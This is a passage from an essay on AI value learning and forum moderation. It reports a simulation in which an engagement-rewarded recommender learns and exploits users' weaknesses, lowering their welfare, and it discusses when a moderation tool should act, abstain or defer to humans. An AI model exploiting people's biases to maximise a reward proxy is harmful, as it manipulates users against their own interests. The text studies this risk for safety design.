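A learner that passes every check may also have learned a good deal that could be used to manipulate people. For example, the corrected human model includes how strongly likes influence each writer. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system with this kind of knowledge can exploit people without giving them anything they value. They conclude that it is safer for an AI system to learn values directly than to learn people's biases and work back to their values.

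They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each video has five features that match or miss a user's preferences, such as its genre, and five that work on the user's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers:

$$P(\text{watches to the end}) = e^{-d_R^2 - d_p^2}, \qquad \text{value to the user} = 10 - 100\,d_R^2$$

Here d_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and d_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Doing something else is worth 0. Suppose one video suits the user well but its tricks don't work on them (d_R² = 0.07, d_p² = 0.70). The user finishes it 46% of the time, and it is worth 3 points. A second video suits the user less but its tricks work (d_R² = d_p² = 0.13). The user finishes it 77% of the time, and it is worth −3. A service rewarded for finished videos will pick the second.

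The full simulation gave similar results. When the service had information about both users' preferences and their weaknesses, users finished 77% of its videos, and the average value to them was about −2.4. When it always picked the video users would most prefer, they finished 46%, and the average value was about +3. Among the services designed to maximize viewing, the one that started with information only about preferences did the least harm at first, but it became more harmful as it learned users' weaknesses.

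One could reply that the harm comes from the system's goal rather than its knowledge. The simulation supports this, because even the service that started with no knowledge moved towards the behavior of the one with full knowledge. Withholding information about biases from a system rewarded for engagement would therefore only delay the harm. But Gorman and Armstrong also worry about systems whose goals developers are still correcting, and these systems would be less able to exploit people's weaknesses during that period if they knew less about them.

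Nobody can learn values entirely directly. Gorman and Armstrong accept that inferring values from behavior requires normative assumptions, and surveys need corrections for people's biases too. This is a good reason to keep the corrections, but developers don't need a permanent file on every user's weaknesses to make them. They could estimate the effect of likes across the whole forum, use it to correct the norm, delete the individual estimates, and give the moderation tool only the corrected norm. The team that ranks posts shouldn't have even the forum-wide estimate, because it could help someone design a more addictive feed.

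Another fair objection is that the simulation can't show how much harm real platforms do. Its formula for users' benefit was a modeling choice, and the service that picks the most valuable video was bound to score best on it. But the argument that a system rewarded for attention will use whatever holds attention doesn't depend on the simulation's numbers.

### When to abstain, ask or use a written rule

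The moderation tool can act on an inferred norm when the estimate has passed the checks for the group concerned, every value in its range supports the same decision, and a moderator can reverse a mistake. Suppose the forum's policy is to remove a kind of comment if more than half of members find it unacceptable. An estimated range of 70% to 85% supports removal even though the exact figure is uncertain.

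If the range is 35% to 65%, the developers should ask people. With 400 randomly chosen members, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is precise enough to decide. The developers should also ask when the tool reaches a group its data hardly covers, such as speakers of a new language, because models are least reliable about how groups differ.

If survey responses are split almost evenly, such as 52% to 48%, the tool should abstain and pass the comment to a human moderator. It should do the same when the comment's meaning depends on context the tool lacks, such as a private joke between friends. The drawback is that the comment stays up while it awaits review, and the person it targets may be reading it.

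A written rule is better when the decision shouldn't depend on what members approve of. Threats and publishing someone's home address are clear cases. So is abuse of a minority when most members enjoy the abuse, because a more accurate estimate of the norm would make the tool worse. People can also read a rule before they post, which they can't do with an estimate that changes every month.

Rules need exceptions. A rule against threats, for example, should leave quoted threats to a human moderator. A model may not find such exceptions by itself. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning before acting moved OLMo-3-7B and GPT-OSS-20B towards a written rule even when following it harmed someone who wasn't present.
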